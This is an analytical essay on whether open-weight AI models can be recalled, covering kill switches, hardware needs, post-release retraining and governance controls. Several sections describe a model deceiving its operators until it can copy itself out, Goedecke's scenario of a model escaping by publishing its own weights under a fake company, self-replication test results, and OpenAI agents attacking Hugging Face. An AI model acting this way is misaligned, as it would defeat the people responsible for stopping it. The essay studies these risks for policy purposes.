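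An open-weight model is easy to run offline, where a remote shutdown signal would not reach it even if no one modified it. Someone running it online could retrain the model or alter the software that runs it. A shutdown response trained into billions of weights would be harder to find than a web address in a program, but retraining might remove it as a side effect, without the holder finding it. Blocking the signal would be simpler than retraining.

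The comparison with WannaCry is imperfect because nobody wanted WannaCry on their computer, and only its attackers had reason to edit it. Holders of an open-weight model chose to download it and may depend on it. If the developer had a switch that could shut the model down at any time, even responsible holders would worry that someone else might learn the signal and turn off their systems. Some would remove the switch for that reason alone.

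An embedded switch could still stop the copies that nobody had altered, which might be most of them. That would be valuable if a flaw were found after release, but it wouldn't stop someone who had disabled the switch in advance.

### Would a more capable model change this?

One reply is that reach matters less as models become more capable. A very capable model disposed to avoid shutdown might deceive its operators or persuade them to leave it running. Gunter and colleagues describe a model that produces the output its designers want to see until it can copy its code to a server outside their control. If that happened, the developer's control of the hardware would have lasted only until the model could escape it. On this view, shutdown ultimately depends on the model's disposition, and arguments about who holds the files are a distraction.

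Thorstad doubts that models are as likely to resist shutdown as this reply assumes. The usual argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown. He answers that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would keep it from achieving many of the others. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. Schlatter and colleagues studied one harmless task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the difficulty in getting models to comply.

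These are fair reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, but they are less reassuring about open-weight models because they mostly concern what a developer's training will produce by default. Someone who holds the weights could deliberately train the model to resist shutdown, whatever it would do by default.

The reply is right that if a model can defeat its operator's hardware controls, the operator can't stop it without its cooperation. Non-resistance is therefore necessary for a sufficiently capable model, even a closed one, but it isn't sufficient. An extremely capable model might always stop when the person running it asks. If it runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it. If the developer publishes the weights and thousands of other people run copies, each copy obeys its own holder and keeps running if that holder wants it to.

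The developer could try to train the model to prioritize the developer's shutdown requests over the holder's. To preserve that training, the model would have to resist the holder's attempts to retrain it. But the first requirement Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent includes tolerating attempts to alter it. They assumed it was clear who "the programmers" were. After the weights are published, the developer and every holder who retrains the model could count as programmers, and an agent can't accept correction from all of them when they disagree.

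## Does capability make no difference?

Capability makes no difference to whether anyone can recall a published model. The most capable open models tend to be easier to stop in practice, because they are usually very large and need hardware that is difficult to hide. Capability has a much bigger effect on how much a failed recall matters. It can also matter for closed models, since a capable enough model might publish its own weights.

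### Recalling a large model

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test of the claim about recall because it is one of the strongest open-weight models so far. Moonshot launched it as a service in mid-July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, on 27 July, according to *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社. During those ten days, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 from everyone. Within half an hour of the weights' publication, the model topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with more than 4,000 likes. Moonshot could no longer recall K3, even though publishing the weights had not made it more capable.

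K3's size slows its spread a little. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Downloading them takes about three hours at one gigabit per second and more than a day at 100 megabits per second. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, but several people had already saved it. Fewer might have done so if the file had been as big as K3's. But a single finished download is enough to defeat a recall, and an ordinary external hard drive can hold 1.4 terabytes.

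### The hardware needed to run it

Running a model is much harder than storing it. To answer at a useful speed, the model's weights have to sit in fast memory, so the number of parameters sets a rough minimum for the hardware. Holders can lower that minimum by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × 0.5 bytes

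The largest version of Google's Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters, so its weights need 13.5 GB of memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need to use a released model, reports that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. That brings the total to about 16 GB, which fits on a good laptop.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. At 4 bits each, they take 1.4 terabytes, which matches the figure in Digital Trends. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 H100s for the weights alone, and 21 with the extra 20%.

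| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | With 20% extra | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 GB | A laptop |
| Gemma 3, largest version | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | A good laptop |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 243 GB | 4 H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 1.7 TB | 21 H100s |

Twenty-one H100s cost roughly $525,000, not including servers, at the early-2025 price of about $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues give. Most people who use K3 will therefore use it through a company. 财联社 reported that on the day Moonshot published the weights, Huawei announced that its chips could run K3, and Alibaba Cloud and specialist hosts outside China, such as Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, made the model available.

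A government can find companies like these, and each can stop serving K3 on its own machines. Most use of K3 is therefore probably easier to stop than most use of Gemma, although nobody can recall either model. This is why some proposals treat hardware as a control point. But K3's hosts answer to different governments, so knowing where they are doesn't give any one government power over them all.

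K3 could probably also run on fewer than 18 H100s, because it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7%, for each piece of text it produces. Someone with a copy could probably keep the rest in cheaper, slower memory and wait longer for each answer. That would be too slow for a large automated fraud, but it might be fast enough for someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon.

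### The barrier gets lower

The hardware needed to run a published model gets cheaper, and the model's weights stay as useful as they were. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so 12 H200s could run K3 in place of 21 H100s.

The prices that companies charge for running models on their own servers can also drop quickly. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) cost $16 from Llama 3.1 405B and $1.10, or 93% less, from DeepSeek V3, which came out about five months later. These were the two best open models on the ranking they used. The comparison covers two different designs at a single moment, so it's a poor guide to how fast prices fall in general.

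The more important change may be that small models learn to do things that only large ones could do before. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia describes retraining several of Meta's Llama 3 models to reason at length before answering. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 61.3% on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths contest for school pupils. The original Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger and was less than a year old, scored 20%. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the small model would take up about 4 GB, though it could lose some accuracy.

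Some abilities seem to depend more on model size than others do. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters in the same way. The smaller model achieved 90% of the larger one's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, but only 69% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. A model small enough to run on a laptop may reason well about a document it is given and still have much less factual knowledge than a large model.

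Even so, a developer that publishes a large model on the grounds that few people can run it should expect more people to be able to run it every year.

### What a release adds

How much a failed recall matters depends on what the model lets people do that they couldn't do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already create. If an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but a public encyclopedia has the same information, recalling the model would achieve little.

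Kapoor and colleagues propose working out marginal risk in six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and sets out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, they found that six were incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

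They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They saw more added risk in faked sexual images of real people, because people can fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of a particular person, the safeguards are easy to remove, and many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

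These image generators can't write a program or plan a task, and they are weak by most measures of general capability. But marginal risk depends on the specific skill a model offers and who else offers it, so a modest model can have a high marginal risk, while a much stronger one may add little to what is already available.

The judgement about software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. By June 2026 the US government was worried enough about AI models' skill in this area to restrict Fable 5. The six steps still apply, but an analyst who followed them today might reach a different conclusion.

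Kapoor and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. This matters a lot for recall, because a developer that could foresee every harm before release would have much less need to withdraw the model afterwards. The method also leaves out AI takeover scenarios and the benefits of release.

Each release also becomes part of the starting point for assessing the next. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack. No single release looks important, but together they add a full percentage point. Recalling only the last model would remove just 0.1 points of that. Assessments of marginal risk can be right for all ten releases and still allow a total increase that nobody would have accepted at the start.

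### Models can improve after release

Tests on release day can understate what a model will eventually do, because holders can retrain it with methods discovered later.

The best-known demonstration is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven hours of a single chip's time. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The software then added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, and the model often went back and corrected a mistake. This raised the score to 17 without further training.

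*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a longer account that includes the s1 work, concludes that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights". If so, a release-day test of Qwen would have missed an ability that the weights nearly had. But Qwen improved partly because it could imitate worked reasoning from a better model, which Google had built since Qwen's release.

It would be easy to conclude that anyone could turn Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, into a reasoning model for almost nothing. The s1 experiment doesn't show that, because its base model was a different one and about a thirteenth of the size. Two teams did convert Llama 3.1 405B in 2025, and both did far more work:

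- Teknium and colleagues used about 5 million training examples and 71,616 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. That is about 16 days if all 192 of their chips ran at once.
- Nvidia first cut the model from 405 billion to 253 billion parameters, so that it would run on one server with eight H100s. One later stage of training took about 140,000 H100 hours, or a fifteenth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

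| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, as published | 20.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Nvidia's conversion | 80.8% | 72.5% | 76.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B, by Teknium and colleagues | 81.9% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, for comparison | 79.8% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

The two teams ran their tests separately, so the small differences between their models mean little. The gains over the original Llama are far too large to be explained by differences in testing. As published, the model failed every problem in AIME 2025, a contest held after its release. A year later, versions of it solved about three quarters of them.

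A low-compute method like s1 might have achieved part of this on the large Llama model, but probably not all of it. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that performance on programming problems kept improving as the training set grew from 25,000 to 736,000 examples. Realistically, upgrading a very large model takes weeks and a data centre, which many companies can afford, while a smaller model can improve a lot in an afternoon.

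The same round of retraining that made Llama more capable also made it refuse fewer requests. Teknium and colleagues built a test from requests that leading models usually turn down, on which a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. The original Llama scored 21.7, and Hermes 4, the retrained version, scored 57.1 with reasoning switched on.

Even this may have added little risk at the time, because anyone could already download an open reasoning model that was about as good. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025, before either team finished.

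Improvements made to models after release would matter much more if developers stopped publishing new weights. The last published models would then be the best that anyone could run privately, so people would have a strong reason to keep upgrading them. Open models would therefore keep improving after a ban on new releases.

### Could a closed model publish itself?

A closed model can become impossible to recall if someone steals it, and a capable enough model might cause the same problem by copying itself. Greater capability could therefore eventually make closed models harder to recall.

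In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, or 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of poorly secured systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

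The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-replication tests. The institute still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Its tests used simplified environments, and in practice a model has to complete every step in a row to copy itself. A model that had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. A real developer's security team would also be trying to stop it. Models have improved since 2025, so these results are better evidence of what makes self-replication difficult than of how difficult it is now.

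A leading model's size is another obstacle. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke guesses that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If the model broke into a data centre and ran itself there, it would tie up millions of dollars' worth of equipment, and somebody would notice.

He suggests that such a model could get around this by persuading people to run it openly. It would post its weights under the name of an invented company, as if they were an ordinary new release. Hosting companies compete to offer strong open models, so they would supply the hardware, and customers would pay for it. The original developer would probably recognise its own model before long, but by then other people would have copies.

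Several hosts offered K3 on the day Moonshot published it, which supports one part of this story. But K3 came from a well-known company that had already been running it for ten days. Hosts would have more reason to be suspicious of an equally good model from an unknown company. Goedecke replies that DeepSeek was fairly obscure before its first release.

The hardest step comes earlier, when the model would have to get hold of its own weights, which laboratories guard closely, and send out a very large file without anyone stopping it. It would also have to act as if it wanted to. Goedecke thinks models with stronger personalities might come to act out of something like self-interest, but he gives no evidence that any model has tried to get its weights out.

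If a model did publish its own weights, its developer could not recall them, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA's. The model's capability would have affected how the weights became public, but not whether anyone could recall them afterwards.

### Stopping a model or stopping a capability

Switching off a closed model doesn't remove its abilities from the world if other models have them too, or soon will. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a government suspends a closed model because of something it can do, the suspension keeps that ability out of the public's hands only until an open model catches up. The time this buys is roughly:

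time bought = lag of open models − time since the closed model's release

Suspending a model has no benefit if an open-weight model with the same ability is already available. Ending a suspension early also reduces its benefit.

| Lag of open models | Suspended after 3 days | Suspended after 3 months | Suspended after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | About 2 months | None | None |
| 4 months | About 4 months | 1 month | None |
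| 8 months | About 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. If open-weight models took the average time to catch up, they would match it in early October 2026, so an indefinite suspension would have gained almost four months. If Amazon's researchers had not found the weakness until the autumn, suspending the model would have gained very little time.

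An average lag can be misleading about a particular skill. Moonshot published K3's weights 48 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot accepts that K3 trails the best closed models overall, but says it did better than Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A suspension that began on 12 June would therefore have delayed open-weight access to that skill by about six weeks. This estimate relies on Moonshot's own tests, which may overstate K3's ability. The suspension may not have delayed access at all to the skill that prompted the order, since Anthropic says that weaker models could already find the same vulnerabilities.

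A suspension could also lengthen the lag. Digital Trends reported that White House officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers, and that the company hadn't publicly responded. If the officials are right, keeping Fable 5 offline might have delayed K3 or made it weaker.

Suspending a model also has a drawback, because some of its users will move to an open one. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. Moonshot couldn't have banned people running K3 on their own hardware.

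None of this applies when the problem is a fault in one particular model. When OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, it didn't matter how far behind the open models were, because there was no reason to expect the same fault in them. The withdrawal worked for as long as OpenAI kept that version offline.

When the problem is a dangerous ability, the value of a suspension depends on what people do with the time. Four months is long enough to fix many of the software flaws a model has found and to warn the companies that use the affected programs. It is probably too short for a country to pass a law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, let alone for other countries to do the same.

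## Can a published model be made stoppable again?

No proposal so far would let anyone recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some would make it easier to stop many of its running instances. Others would let a developer keep an off switch if it built one in before release. The most far-reaching proposals tend to be the most intrusive, because somebody would have to monitor other people's computers or be able to turn them off.

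| Proposal | Which copies it could stop | Who would hold the switch | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing downloads and ending hosting | Those at companies that cooperate or must obey | Download sites and hosts | In use |
| Export controls | Mainly models not yet published | A government | The US has used them against a closed model |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Any running on chips with this feature | A chip maker or government | A proposal |
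| An off switch for large computing sites | Those running at monitored sites | One or more governments | A research agenda |
| Encrypted weights with an expiring key | Copies released this way, unless someone extracts the weights | The developer | Early research |
| Filtering dangerous topics out of training data | None | Nobody | Tested on fairly small models |

### Download sites and hosts

Taking a model off download sites slows its spread but can't undo the release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The institute suggests that developers also offer a safer replacement, so that people stop using the old model sooner. This would help most with people who don't particularly want to keep the faulty version.

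A site has to find a model before removing it, and Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar platforms can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Searching for a file's hash misses converted and fine-tuned versions, but researchers have developed methods that compare models' weights. Some reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and others test statistically whether two models were trained independently. A site could use these methods to look for a withdrawn model's descendants as well as exact copies. The UK institute warns that people can evade such tracing with some effort, and thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to build tracing into their systems.

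Companies that run models for customers may matter more than download sites for controlling a published model, especially one too big for most people's hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best-placed point of control. Much open-model use already goes through such firms. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its figures leave out anyone who runs a model at home.

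Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers in one evening, and a company hosting an open model could presumably do the same on its own servers. But the company has no power over the hospital's server or over a host in another country. Someone planning a crime would also have good reason to avoid hosts that check what their customers do.

### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. These could be the supply of chips, the companies that host models, or the developer before it publishes anything, but not thousands of private disks.

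US rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the requirement didn't cover open-weight models. The requirement also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

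That exemption makes sense, because there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that each strong open release could free some closed models from control, so foreign developers would have partly determined which models the American rule covered. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before this could happen on any scale.

The order against Fable 5 took a different form, an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The June letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had consistently held that using cloud software was not an export, as long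 as no technology or source code changed hands.

Publishing weights hands over a file, so it fits the older idea of an export better than answering a customer's questions does. A letter forbidding an American developer to publish would still have to arrive before the weights went online, and it might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

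Such a letter couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. China's government might have been able to. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Such limits could keep future Chinese models from spreading, but they wouldn't bring back copies of K3 already in other countries.

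Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who is downloading them, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The checks would, however, give the developer a list of the first recipients, whom it could warn about a flaw if it later withdrew the model. The list would become less complete each time a recipient passed the file on.

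### Chips that need permission to run

Chips are easier to control than weights, because few companies can make advanced ones and nobody can copy a chip over the internet. One proposal is to check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

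Location tracking could help a government find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop them from running. A chip with a renewable licence might run for 30 days and then need a new message, signed with a secret key, to continue. If whoever held the key refused to sign, every model on that chip would stop, including any with public weights. The person running the model wouldn't have to cooperate, and nobody would have to find their copy of the weights.

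The scheme would cover only chips built with the feature. Suppose a million older data-centre chips are in use when it begins, and 99% eventually wear out or are replaced. The remaining 10,000 could still run about 476 instances of K3, at 21 chips each. Huawei's chips can also run K3, and a licence controlled by the United States wouldn't apply to them. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 don't need data-centre chips.

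Chips sold before a scheme begins add to the number it would not cover. In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Twelve H200s together have enough memory for K3.

#### Surveillance and power

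A licence of this kind applies to everything a chip does, whether it is producing a hospital's summaries or running a fraud. To stop one model and leave everything else running, officials would need somebody to inspect what each chip was doing. Holders could disguise a model by converting or retraining it, so the inspection would have to be fairly intrusive. Officials would have to choose between stopping all the work on a chip and monitoring private computing, which for the hospital could include patients' notes.

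Whoever held the signing key would also have great power. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France, speaking about closed models, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. The National Law Review notes that part of the appeal of Chinese open models is that they are "free of an American off switch", but chip licences could give them one. A government, or anyone who stole the key, could use the switch against a newspaper or a political opponent.

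Dividing the key between countries would reduce this danger. If a renewal needed signatures from any three of five countries, turning the chips off would take three refusals, so no country could do it alone. But that would also prevent a country from acting alone in an emergency, and any three governments could still agree to misuse the switch.

### An off switch for large computing sites

Governments could try to control whole computing sites without building anything into the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt dangerous AI activity on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of current AI development. Many people dispute that prediction, but Barnett and Scher argue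 that governments should be able to stop AI development even if they never decide to.

Companies are already finding it hard to build an off switch for their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so no single switch can turn it off. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI has authority over its own servers, but an international off switch would need similar procedures at sites owned by competing companies, under governments that may not trust one another.

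#### How far can models spread before this stops working?

The spread of published models could make an off switch infeasible, but the number of copies matters less than the hardware needed to run them. Barnett and Scher say that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Running K3 takes about 21 chips. If governments monitored every site with at least 1,000 chips, they could stop the training of new leading models, but K3 could still run at a site almost 50 times smaller than the monitoring threshold.

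Lowering the limit to 20 chips would require monitoring many universities, hospitals and small companies. Catching a dangerous model that fits on a laptop would require monitoring laptops. An off switch is therefore most useful before anyone publishes a model dangerous enough to need it. Afterwards, it could still interrupt large-scale use and prevent stronger models from being built.

Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable open models if governments continue to regulate lightly, so they don't assume there is much time. They don't claim to have a finished design, and their paper lists about 400 research questions, including how to use controls on chips to enforce a long halt, how the computing needed for leading models is changing, and which computers governments would have to monitor once a halt began.

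They judge that their plan carries a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but a medium risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as a lasting global dictatorship. Because they favour the plan, the medium rating is a significant concession.

### Extreme measures

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider much more destructive options. In a study for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

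One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics below, but the strongest effects of each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Even then the result would be uncertain. A metal-clad building without windows can reduce the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The explosions could also destroy power grids, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war.

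Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and would not need the lookups. Physically cutting the connections would be harder, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, over 1,500 places where networks exchange traffic, and many private links.

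Vermeer also considers releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Such programs are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it from each machine. The problem is worse with published models, because a copy on a laptop doesn't need the internet. A shutdown would cut most customers off from closed models while leaving the hospital's copy of gpt-oss-20b working.

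The study leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better whenever responders know where the AI is running. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. The same advice applies to a published model, since protecting its possible targets doesn't require finding every copy.

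### Locks on the weights

A developer could try to keep the ability to shut a model down by encrypting the weights before release. With hardware locking, only approved secure chips can run the model. In one possible design, the chip would decrypt the weights in protected memory and never reveal the unencrypted file. If the chip also needed a new key every month, the developer could stop a copy, even one on the hospital's server, by withholding the next key.

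This works only as long as nobody extracts the plain weights. Suppose 10,000 people hold the encrypted model, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of extracting them. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

That person could publish an unlocked file, and anyone could then run the model without a key. A monthly key would be much weaker without secure hardware, because the weights must be unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and the computer's owner could copy them.

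Casper and colleagues think hardware locking would be practical for niche uses at best. The specialised hardware could cost too much for smaller developers, and holders would lose some of the benefits of an open model. A hospital, for example, couldn't rely on its copy if a missed renewal or the developer's bankruptcy could turn it off.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid the need for secure chips. The developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting users' requests for it. If the developer stopped encrypting requests, every copy would become useless. So far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

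A developer could also split the model, with some layers on the user's machine and the rest on its own server. The user's part can't produce an answer alone, so turning off the server would stop the model for everyone. But the two parts have to communicate for each piece of text, which slows the model down. Attackers can also reconstruct small missing parts, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

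Casper and colleagues don't count any of these methods as open-weight release, because users can't run the full model independently. This is also why the methods could make a model stoppable. A developer could use them for a new model, but not for one whose plain weights are already public.

### Limiting what the model knows

If nobody can stop a published model, a developer can still try to make it less dangerous. Most safeguards added after training are easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests removing dangerous material, in this case biology that could be relevant to biological weapons, from the training data so that the model never learns it.

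The researchers first used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents. About 92% of the main training documents passed a check against this list. In one version of the filter, the researchers then ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models.

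They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics than one trained on unfiltered text, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Finally, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. That is about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, so the fine-tuning was still a small effort compared with building a model.

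The method has a large gap because a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in a request or lets the model search for it. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking helped against supplied information, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

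The models were also weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it could answer about half the questions on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. Filtering may work less well on a much stronger model that can infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

Later evidence is mixed. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They suggest that the details of the filtering may matter, and developers often don't disclose those details. They also report that even the best tamper-resistant methods tend to fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders test them, although their creators often claim they withstand thousands. The *Deep Ignorance* result will be more convincing if other teams try hard to break it and fail.

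Ten thousand steps is also less of a barrier than it sounds. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right training text could be harder, but nobody knows how much harder. The UK AI Security Institute still considers careful selection of training data one of the two most important techniques for managing open models. Its endorsement isn't independent, because some of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

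Filtering seems to work better on areas of knowledge than on behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that it doesn't give models a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests. Accepting shutdown is also a behaviour, so filtering probably won't keep a model accepting shutdown after it is retrained.

Even perfect filtering wouldn't make a published model stoppable. A filtered copy on a stranger's laptop would contain less information about pathogens, but its holder could keep running it for as long as they wanted. Filtering might be enough if pathogens were the only concern, but it wouldn't help if researchers later found that the model left drug allergies out of patients' notes.

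### Access without public weights

Developers can offer some of the benefits of an open model without publishing the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, customers train their own version while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can stop every version, but a hospital using one would have to send its data to those servers.

Casper and colleagues suggest hosted fine-tuning as a trial before open release. The developer could watch what people do when free to change the model, and cancel the release if the results were alarming. A realistic trial would have to let some people attempt harmful changes that an ordinary commercial service would block. Moonshot had some opportunity to notice problems during the ten days it hosted K3 before publication, but a longer trial would reveal more.

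The UK institute recommends letting auditors examine and fine-tune a model's weights before release, because testing only its answers can't show what it might do after someone alters it. If the auditors work on the developer's machines, the developer keeps control of the weights.

A developer can also give copies to a small group of approved recipients. They can run the model privately and study or modify its weights, but the developer has to trust all of them to delete it on request and never leak it. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 5% chance of leaking the file, the chance that none does is about 36%. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and its weights leaked publicly about a week later.

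| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their own tasks | Yes |
| Audit on the developer's machines | Study and alter the weights | Yes |
| Split model | Run part of the model themselves | Yes, unless someone reconstructs the rest |
| Copies for approved recipients | Run, study and modify it privately | Only if they all cooperate and nobody leaks it |
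| Public weights | All of this, and share it with anyone | No |

With an approved copy, the hospital would keep its notes inside the building, and OpenAI would at least know whom to warn about a flaw. But a student or a small clinic abroad might never get approval, and public weights are most valuable to people like them.

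## What follows for shutdown laws and for decisions to publish weights?

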